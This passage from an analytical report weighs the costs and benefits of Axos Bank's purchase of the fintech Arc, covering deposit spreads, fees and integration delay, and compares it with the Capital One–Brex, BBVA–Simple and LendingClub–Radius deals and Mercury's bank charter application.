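Cash that Arc's customers have put into Treasury bills is worth much less to Axos. If Axos drew that cash into deposits by matching the 3.57% that Arc's basic plan advertised in October, it would save only 0.43% compared with paying an institution 4%. It would also lose Arc's fee, probably about 0.45%, so it would be no better off than if it had left the money in Treasury bills.

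### Fees, the purchase price and delay

Arc's fee income reduces the deposits Axos needs. If Arc brings in $4 million a year from card payments, memberships, invested cash and the debt marketplace, deposits have to cover only the other $8 million. At a 2% spread, that takes $400 million in deposits instead of $600 million. Arc's actual fee income isn't public, but it didn't cover Arc's costs.

The purchase price pushes the figure back up, because Axos could have used the money for something else. In the June quarter, it bought back shares at an average of $87.95. Axos earned $8.48 a share over the year, a 9.6% return on that price. To match that, a $30 million purchase would have to earn $2.9 million a year after tax, or about $3.9 million before tax. That would take almost $200 million of extra deposits at a 2% spread, offsetting nearly all the benefit of the $4 million in fees.

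Delay also raises the cost. Axos has been paying for Arc since July. If connecting the two companies' systems takes a year, Axos will have spent $12 million before the first deposit arrives. If $800 million then moves over at once and earns a 2% spread, Axos would make $16 million a year against costs of $12 million. It would need three more years to recover the first year's $12 million, though fees would shorten that time.

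Axos can get deposits more cheaply by buying them from another bank. Garrabrants said that taking on the Jenius and Capital One deposits hardly affects Axos's costs, because its existing systems can handle many more accounts. At an illustrative premium of 1%, $600 million of deposits would cost $6 million once, half of what Arc costs every year. But online savers usually choose a bank for its interest rate, so their money may save Axos very little. The case for Arc depends on attracting businesses' operating cash, which costs a bank less in interest but is harder to buy from another bank.

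### Does Arc have enough deposits?

On the July call, Garrabrants said that once the deposits move, "there'll be more benefit than there is cost", and joked that Walsh was "sandbagging", or deliberately setting expectations low. Neither executive gave a deposit total to support his prediction.

If Garrabrants was counting only fees and the deposits Arc already controls, the claim implies that Arc's customers hold at least a few hundred million dollars. With $4 million of fees, breaking even would take $400 million in deposits at a 2% spread, or $200 million if the accounts paid no interest and saved Axos 4%. But he may also have been counting new customers, or existing ones that Axos would otherwise lose.

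Arc's losses suggest a loose upper limit on how much invested cash it earned fees on. If its costs before the sale were also about $12 million a year, and it charged 0.45% on invested cash, $2.7 billion would have been enough to make it profitable. Since Arc was losing money, it must have had less than that, and probably far less because it also earned other fees.

Arc would reach the $600 million target with 1,000 companies keeping an average of $600,000 each. That average is plausible for startups that have recently raised venture capital, and Arc claimed to have just over 1,000 startups on its platform as early as 2022. But Arc didn't say how many of them kept much cash there, and startups' balances fall as they spend what they raised.

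Axos's small-business clients could help pay for Arc, but only through deposits that are new to Axos or would otherwise have left. These clients have about $1.0 billion on deposit at Axos. If businesses that outgrow their accounts withdraw $100 million a year, and Arc halves that loss, Axos will keep an extra $50 million in the first year and up to $250 million after five. At a 2% spread, $250 million earns $5 million a year, less than half of Arc's running cost. Axos would still need deposits from Arc's customers, or deposits that its small-business clients now keep at other banks.

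Investors will find it hard to tell from Axos's overall results whether Arc has reached break-even. Axos has about $28 billion of interest-earning assets, so an extra $12 million a year would raise its net interest margin by only about 0.04 percentage points. The margin rose by 0.10 points in the September quarter, when Arc's deposits had probably not begun to move. To show that Arc was paying off, Axos would have to publish Arc's deposits and fees separately.

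### Analysts and investors

The analysts on the July call were friendly. Peterson, of Needham & Company, called Arc "a really interesting acquisition and a good fit" and asked how it would bring in deposits and fees over time. Garrabrants talked at length about Arc's product and its AI but gave no target for deposits or fees.

David Feaster of the investment bank Raymond James was more concerned about Axos's workload. He noted that Axos had announced three deposit deals in six months, which was "a lot at one time", and asked whether it wanted more. Garrabrants said that connecting Arc would not be "overwhelming" and that Axos was still looking for acquisitions. When David Chiaverini of Jefferies, another investment bank, asked about the net interest margin, management forecast that it would stay fairly stable, even with Arc's deposits still to come. The forecast fits with Arc's deposits being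 small compared with Axos's.

The share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the deal. Axos's shares traded at $98.48 just before the July results, according to the Associated Press, and at $97.86 just after, according to StockStory. Investors were reacting to the whole quarter, including adjusted earnings 17% above analysts' estimates.

Even a very pessimistic view of Arc among investors would have been hard to detect in Axos's share price. At $98.48, the shares traded at 11.6 times yearly earnings. At that multiple, if investors had expected Axos to pay Arc's costs forever and get nothing back, the lost profit of $8.8 million a year would have cut Axos's market value by about $100 million, or $1.80 a share. Bank shares often move that much in a day for unrelated reasons. By October 29, Axos's market value had fallen by $390 million, to $5.19 billion, a larger drop than Arc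 could have caused.

Axos does not appear to have published a forecast of Arc's income or deposits since the July call, or to have updated Walsh's estimate of its costs.

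## How have other combinations of banks and fintechs turned out?

Results have been mixed, and no earlier deal closely matches Axos and Arc. BBVA, a Spanish bank, bought the fintech Simple and closed it seven years later. LendingClub, an online lender, became profitable after it bought a bank, though the end of the pandemic slump also helped. Capital One has owned Brex only since April 2026, so it's too early to judge that deal. Mercury, the company most like Arc, applied for its own bank charter and doesn't have all its approvals yet.

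| Combination | Agreed or applied | Completed | Price | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA buys Simple | February 2014 | 2014 | About $117 million | Closed in 2021 |
| LendingClub buys Radius Bank | February 2020 | February 2021 | $185 million when announced | Profitable each year from 2021 to 2024 |
| Capital One buys Brex | January 2026 | April 2026 | About $4.5 billion, plus $1.1 billion of debt repaid | Still running, with no separate results |
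| Mercury seeks a charter | December 2025 | Opening expected in 2027 | At least $300 million of capital | Two of three main approvals, both conditional |
| Axos buys Arc | July 2026 | July 2026 | Undisclosed | Still running, accounts probably not moved |

### Capital One and Brex

Brex offers company cards, expense software and business accounts, and advertises AI agents that reduce manual review and control spending (Brex, 2026). Like Arc, it first served startups. Capital One already lent to small businesses through its cards and wanted a larger share of the business payments market.

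The price Capital One paid for Brex fell between the announcement and the closing. Bloomberg's *Capital One Agrees to Acquire Fintech Brex for $5.1 Billion* (2026) gave it as $5.15 billion, about half in cash and half in shares. Capital One's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report, records about $4.5 billion, with $2.6 billion in cash and $1.9 billion in shares. Capital One issued 10.6 million shares, so each was worth about $179. If the two companies fixed that number at the announcement in January, each share was worth around $240 then, and the fall in Capital One's share price explains nearly all of the difference.

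Investors had valued Brex at $12.3 billion in 2021, so many people saw the sale as a disappointment. Walker (2026) disagreed in *Brex Selling to Capital One for 5.5B Is a Clear Success*, arguing that valuations in 2021 were absurd for nearly everyone. That is a fair point about Brex's founders and early investors, but anyone who bought shares at the peak price may have lost money.

Brex was in a far stronger position than Arc when it sold. Sacra's *Capital One's $5.15B Brex Acquisition* put Brex's revenue at $700 million a year in August 2025, growing 50% annually.

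Chief executive Richard Fairbank described the first 100 days on Capital One's July results call. He said Brex was already benefiting from Capital One's brand and from cheaper funding, according to the transcript published by VectorShift, and the bank had begun passing it promising sales leads. Capital One still has to build data links and adjust its models to Brex's customers before it can use its full marketing operation. Offering Brex's features to Capital One's own small-business cardholders will also require integration work.

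Capital One got the cheaper funding quickly because Brex had debt to replace. It repaid $1.1 billion of that debt immediately after closing and could fund the same card balances from its own resources. If the debt cost 7% a year and Capital One's own funding costs 3%, for example, that saves $44 million a year without customers doing anything. Axos can't get much of this benefit from Arc, because outside lenders make most of the loans Arc arranges. Axos's main gain depends on moving customers' deposits, which is slower and gives customers a reason to leave.

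Analysts asked when the Brex purchase would pay off. According to VectorShift's summary of the questions, Fairbank replied that Capital One was not aiming to maximise near-term returns and would invest in Brex for long-lived income while measuring the returns carefully. His answer gives investors no date by which to judge whether the purchase has failed, though the approach may be sensible.

Capital One reports Brex's results within its domestic card business, so outsiders can't measure Brex's progress for themselves. Card spending in that business rose about 14% over the year, excluding Discover, another recent purchase. Capital One's chief executive, Richard Fairbank, said most of that growth came from the bank's older business. The bank didn't say how many Brex customers had stayed.

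Buying Brex immediately reduced Capital One's main capital ratio, which compares its core capital with its risk-weighted assets, by about 0.4 percentage points. Regulators make banks deduct goodwill from capital, so the part of a fintech's price recorded as goodwill can no longer support loans. The same rule applies to Axos on a smaller scale. If $15 million of Arc's price was goodwill, as in the earlier example, that capital could have supported about $150 million of assets at Axos's present ratio.

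### BBVA and Simple

Simple offered consumers a checking account with a well-designed app that helped them budget. It had no bank charter, and a partner bank, The Bancorp, held the money of its roughly 100,000 customers. BBVA bought Simple in 2014, promised to keep it as a separate brand, and planned to move the accounts to BBVA's US bank.

After BBVA bought Simple, Simple's customers needed new account numbers and had to redirect their wages and bills. Moving the accounts took more than two years, and customers complained about delays and outages. BBVA wrote down much of Simple's value within three years of the purchase.

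Simple nevertheless survived until BBVA decided to leave the United States. In November 2020, BBVA agreed to sell its US business to PNC, a large American bank, for $11.6 billion. Two months later it announced that it would close Simple, and in May 2021 it moved the accounts to its ordinary US bank. PNC moved them again that October. A customer who stayed throughout would have had accounts at three banks and lost the app, which was probably why they had joined.

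In early 2021, BBVA also closed Azlo, an online account for small businesses that it had backed. Azlo's customers were closer to those Axos wants to reach with Arc, although many were freelancers with simple needs.

Simple's product was quite different from Arc's because it served consumers, who had little need for approval rules or treasury management. But the technical job was similar, since BBVA had to connect a fintech's app to its own bank and move customers from a partner bank. The purchase was also tiny for BBVA, as Arc is for Axos. A bank can be patient with such a small business, but it can also close it without much effect on its profits.

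A change of strategy by BBVA ended Simple, so the integration was not the only cause of the failure, and better software might not have prevented it. Axos has no plan to leave the US market, but a larger bank that already has its own software for small businesses could buy Axos.

### LendingClub and Radius

LendingClub matched people who wanted personal loans with investors who would fund them. A partner bank, WebBank, made the loans, and LendingClub borrowed on credit lines to hold some of them until investors bought them. Buying Radius, an online bank in Boston with about $1.4 billion of assets, allowed LendingClub to make loans itself and fund some of them with deposits.

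Credit lines of this kind typically cost a couple of percentage points more than market interest rates. In 2021, when market rates were close to zero, borrowing $1 billion that way might have cost around $20 million a year. LendingClub paid roughly a third of one percent on its interest-bearing deposits that year, or a little over $3 million for every $1 billion. Its deposit rate rose to around 4% by 2024 as market rates went up, so deposits were cheap only compared with other ways of borrowing.

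| Year | LendingClub's net result |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Loss of $31 million |
| 2020 | Loss of $188 million |
| 2021 | Profit of $19 million |
| 2022 | Profit of $290 million |
| 2023 | Profit of $39 million |
| 2024 | Profit of $51 million |

Two of these years are a poor guide to how much the bank helped. LendingClub cut back its lending sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic, so some recovery was likely with or without a bank. Nearly half of the profit for 2022 came from a one-off tax benefit. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are probably a better guide. LendingClub made a modest profit in those years even though high interest rates made many investors less willing to buy loans, and interest on the loans it kept helped to replace the lost fees. It would probably have done much worse without a bank.

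LendingClub began by letting individuals invest in its loans, but it stopped doing so at the end of 2020, shortly before it became a bank. It dropped Radius's name but kept the bank's online checking account, and it increased deposits to about $9 billion by the end of 2024.

Arc could hardly have bought a bank, as LendingClub did with Radius. Radius cost about six times the total equity Arc had announced raising, and the purchase took almost a year to close because regulators had to approve LendingClub as a bank owner. Arc also lent much less than LendingClub, so it had less to gain from cheap funding.

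The LendingClub case is more useful for judging Arc's debt marketplace. LendingClub planned to keep around 15% to 25% of its loans and sell the rest, and investors continued to buy them even though LendingClub could have kept the best ones. This suggests that outside lenders may stay on Arc's marketplace under Axos. However, LendingClub's investors could compare thousands of similar consumer loans and see how each group performed. A lender on Arc's marketplace assesses one company at a time and would be less likely to notice if Axos took the safest borrowers.

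### Mercury's application for a charter

Mercury has similar customers to Arc and much the same product, including business accounts, cards, bill payments and accounting automation, but is far larger. It says that it has more than 300,000 customers, over $650 million of annualised revenue and four years of profits, and that one in three US startups banks with it.

Mercury made those profits without a charter, providing its accounts through two partner banks, Choice Financial Group and Column. A fintech with enough customers and deposits can evidently do well on its share of what partner banks earn. Arc's failure to make money therefore probably had more to do with its small size than with its lack of a charter.

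Mercury wants a charter for services it can't offer now. Crowdfund Insider's *Mercury Bank Approved for National Bank Charter* (2026) reports that co-founder and chief executive Immad Akhund named Zelle (a US service for instant payments between bank accounts), more lending, and control over payment systems. Lombardo gave similar reasons for selling Arc.

The OCC gave conditional approval on April 24, 2026, about four months after Mercury applied. The FDIC conditionally approved deposit insurance in early September, Banking Dive reported. Mercury's parent still needed the Federal Reserve's approval to own a bank, and does not appear to have received it by early December.

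The OCC's *Corporate Decision #1372* (2026) requires Mercury to put $300 million of capital into its new bank, after paying the costs of setting it up, and to keep capital of at least 10% of assets for three years. At that ratio, $300 million supports $3 billion of assets. Mercury took in over $2 billion of deposits in the weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, so it may have to add capital or move its customers gradually.

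For its first three years, the bank must also give the OCC 60 days' notice before it departs significantly from its business plan, and wait for the OCC to confirm that it doesn't object. This could frustrate a company used to changing its products quickly. The approval expires if Mercury doesn't raise the capital within 12 months or open the bank within 18 months, by October 2027.

Regulators had become more willing to approve new banks by the time Arc sold itself. The OCC received 18 applications for new banks in 2025 and another 22 by August 2026, more than in the nine years before 2020 combined. But approval still isn't automatic. The OCC approved the online lender Upstart's application in July 2026 on the same day it issued its first denial in years, according to *Inside Upstart's journey to get a bank charter approval* (Lucy, 2026).

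Mercury's customers haven't had to move yet. FX News Group's *Mercury secures OCC conditional approval to set up Mercury Bank NA* reported that they would keep the same accounts, products and support while the company organised the bank. Mercury plans to transfer their accounts from its partner banks eventually, so it faces much the same problem as Axos, with many more accounts to move.

In 2025, 73% of Mercury's new customers came from outside technology startups, which suggests that software first built for startups can suit other small businesses. This is somewhat encouraging for Axos, but those customers chose Mercury themselves, while Axos has to persuade existing clients to switch to Arc.

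Mercury's revenue is about $2,200 a year per customer. If Arc brought Axos that much new revenue per customer, around 5,500 customers would cover its $12 million of yearly costs. An ordinary Axos small-business client would probably bring in much less new revenue, because its balance is smaller and Axos already earns a spread on it.

### What do studies of fintech deals find?

Researchers usually measure the effect of an acquisition with an event study, which compares the buyer's share price with the price they would have expected without the news. If a bank's shares normally move in line with the market, and they rise 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, the extra 2 percentage points are the abnormal return.

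Dranev, Frolova and Ochirova (2019), in *The impact of fintech M&A on stock returns*, found that companies buying fintechs earned positive abnormal returns on average in the short term and negative ones in the long term. Investors may have been too optimistic about how easily the buyers could use what they had bought. But the long-term result is weaker evidence, because many other things affect a company's shares over months or years. Neither result helps much in judging the Arc deal, because Arc was too small to move Axos's share price noticeably.

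It is hard to measure the effect of buying a fintech because banks choose whether to buy one, and which one. *How do banks interact with fintech startups?* (Hornuf, Klus and colleagues, 2021) used hand-collected data on the largest banks in Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. It found that banks with a clear digital strategy or a chief digital officer were more likely to form alliances with fintechs, which included both investments and product partnerships. Such banks might have improved their technology and profits anyway.

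For example, suppose deposits grow by 8% a year at banks that have bought fintechs and by 5% at other banks. If the buyers were already growing by 8% before the purchases, the purchases may have added none of the three-point difference. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the change in each buyer's growth with the change at similar banks, but the comparison can still mislead if a bank bought a fintech because it was about to expand for other reasons. A study that looked only at growth after the purchase could wrongly credit Arc for growth at Axos, whose deposits rose 17.9% in the year before it owned Arc.

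Hornuf and colleagues also found that banks tend to invest in small fintechs and form product partnerships with larger ones. One explanation is that a small fintech has less power to protect itself in a contract, and a bank that owns part of it has more control over what it builds. Arc fits that pattern because it was small and Axos wanted Arc's staff to change the product for Axos's own clients.

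The evidence on whether staff stay is better, though it covers technology startups in general. *Predictable Exodus* (Kim, 2018) used US census records to compare workers who joined a company through an acquisition with similar people the company had hired normally. About 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of the normal hires. At those rates, about ten of 30 people who came from Arc would leave in the first year, instead of about four. Acquired workers didn't choose their new employer, which probably explains much of the difference. Retention bonuses can delay departures, but Axos hasn't said whether it offered any.

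### Is Arc more like Brex or Simple?

The best argument for the Arc deal is that Axos was already losing small companies that outgrew its basic account, and it bought a product that could help keep them. It can offer Arc to its existing clients, much as Capital One hopes to bring Brex's features to its own cardholders. BBVA had a less obvious use for Simple, whose consumer accounts competed with its own. Axos also has no branches to protect, and it has moved large numbers of accounts before, including those from Jenius Bank.

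Axos can also start with the easier step of connecting Arc's software to existing Axos accounts. Clients with those accounts may be able to keep their account numbers, and Arc's own customers can stay at Fifth Third until the system has proved reliable. BBVA, by contrast, had to move Simple's customers before it could get much benefit from their deposits.

The argument that the deal will fail starts with Arc's small size. Unlike Brex, which brought Capital One a large, fast-growing business, Arc brought Axos losses and a team that now has several projects at once. If connecting Arc to Axos takes two years and a third of the team leaves in the first year, Axos could be left with software that few people know how to maintain. Axos could then stop developing Arc, saving up to $12 million a year, and most Axos investors would hardly notice.

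Arc's customers also have better alternatives than Simple's did in 2014, when few other banking apps were of similar quality. A startup that dislikes moving to Axos can go to Mercury or Brex, and since it would have to change its account number anyway, it may well compare all three before it agrees to move.

Arc is closer to Simple in its size and in the work needed to move its accounts, but closer to Brex in its product and in why the bank wanted it. The similarity to Brex probably matters more for Axos's existing small-business clients, who could benefit even if many of Arc's startups leave. Simple is the more relevant warning for the startups.
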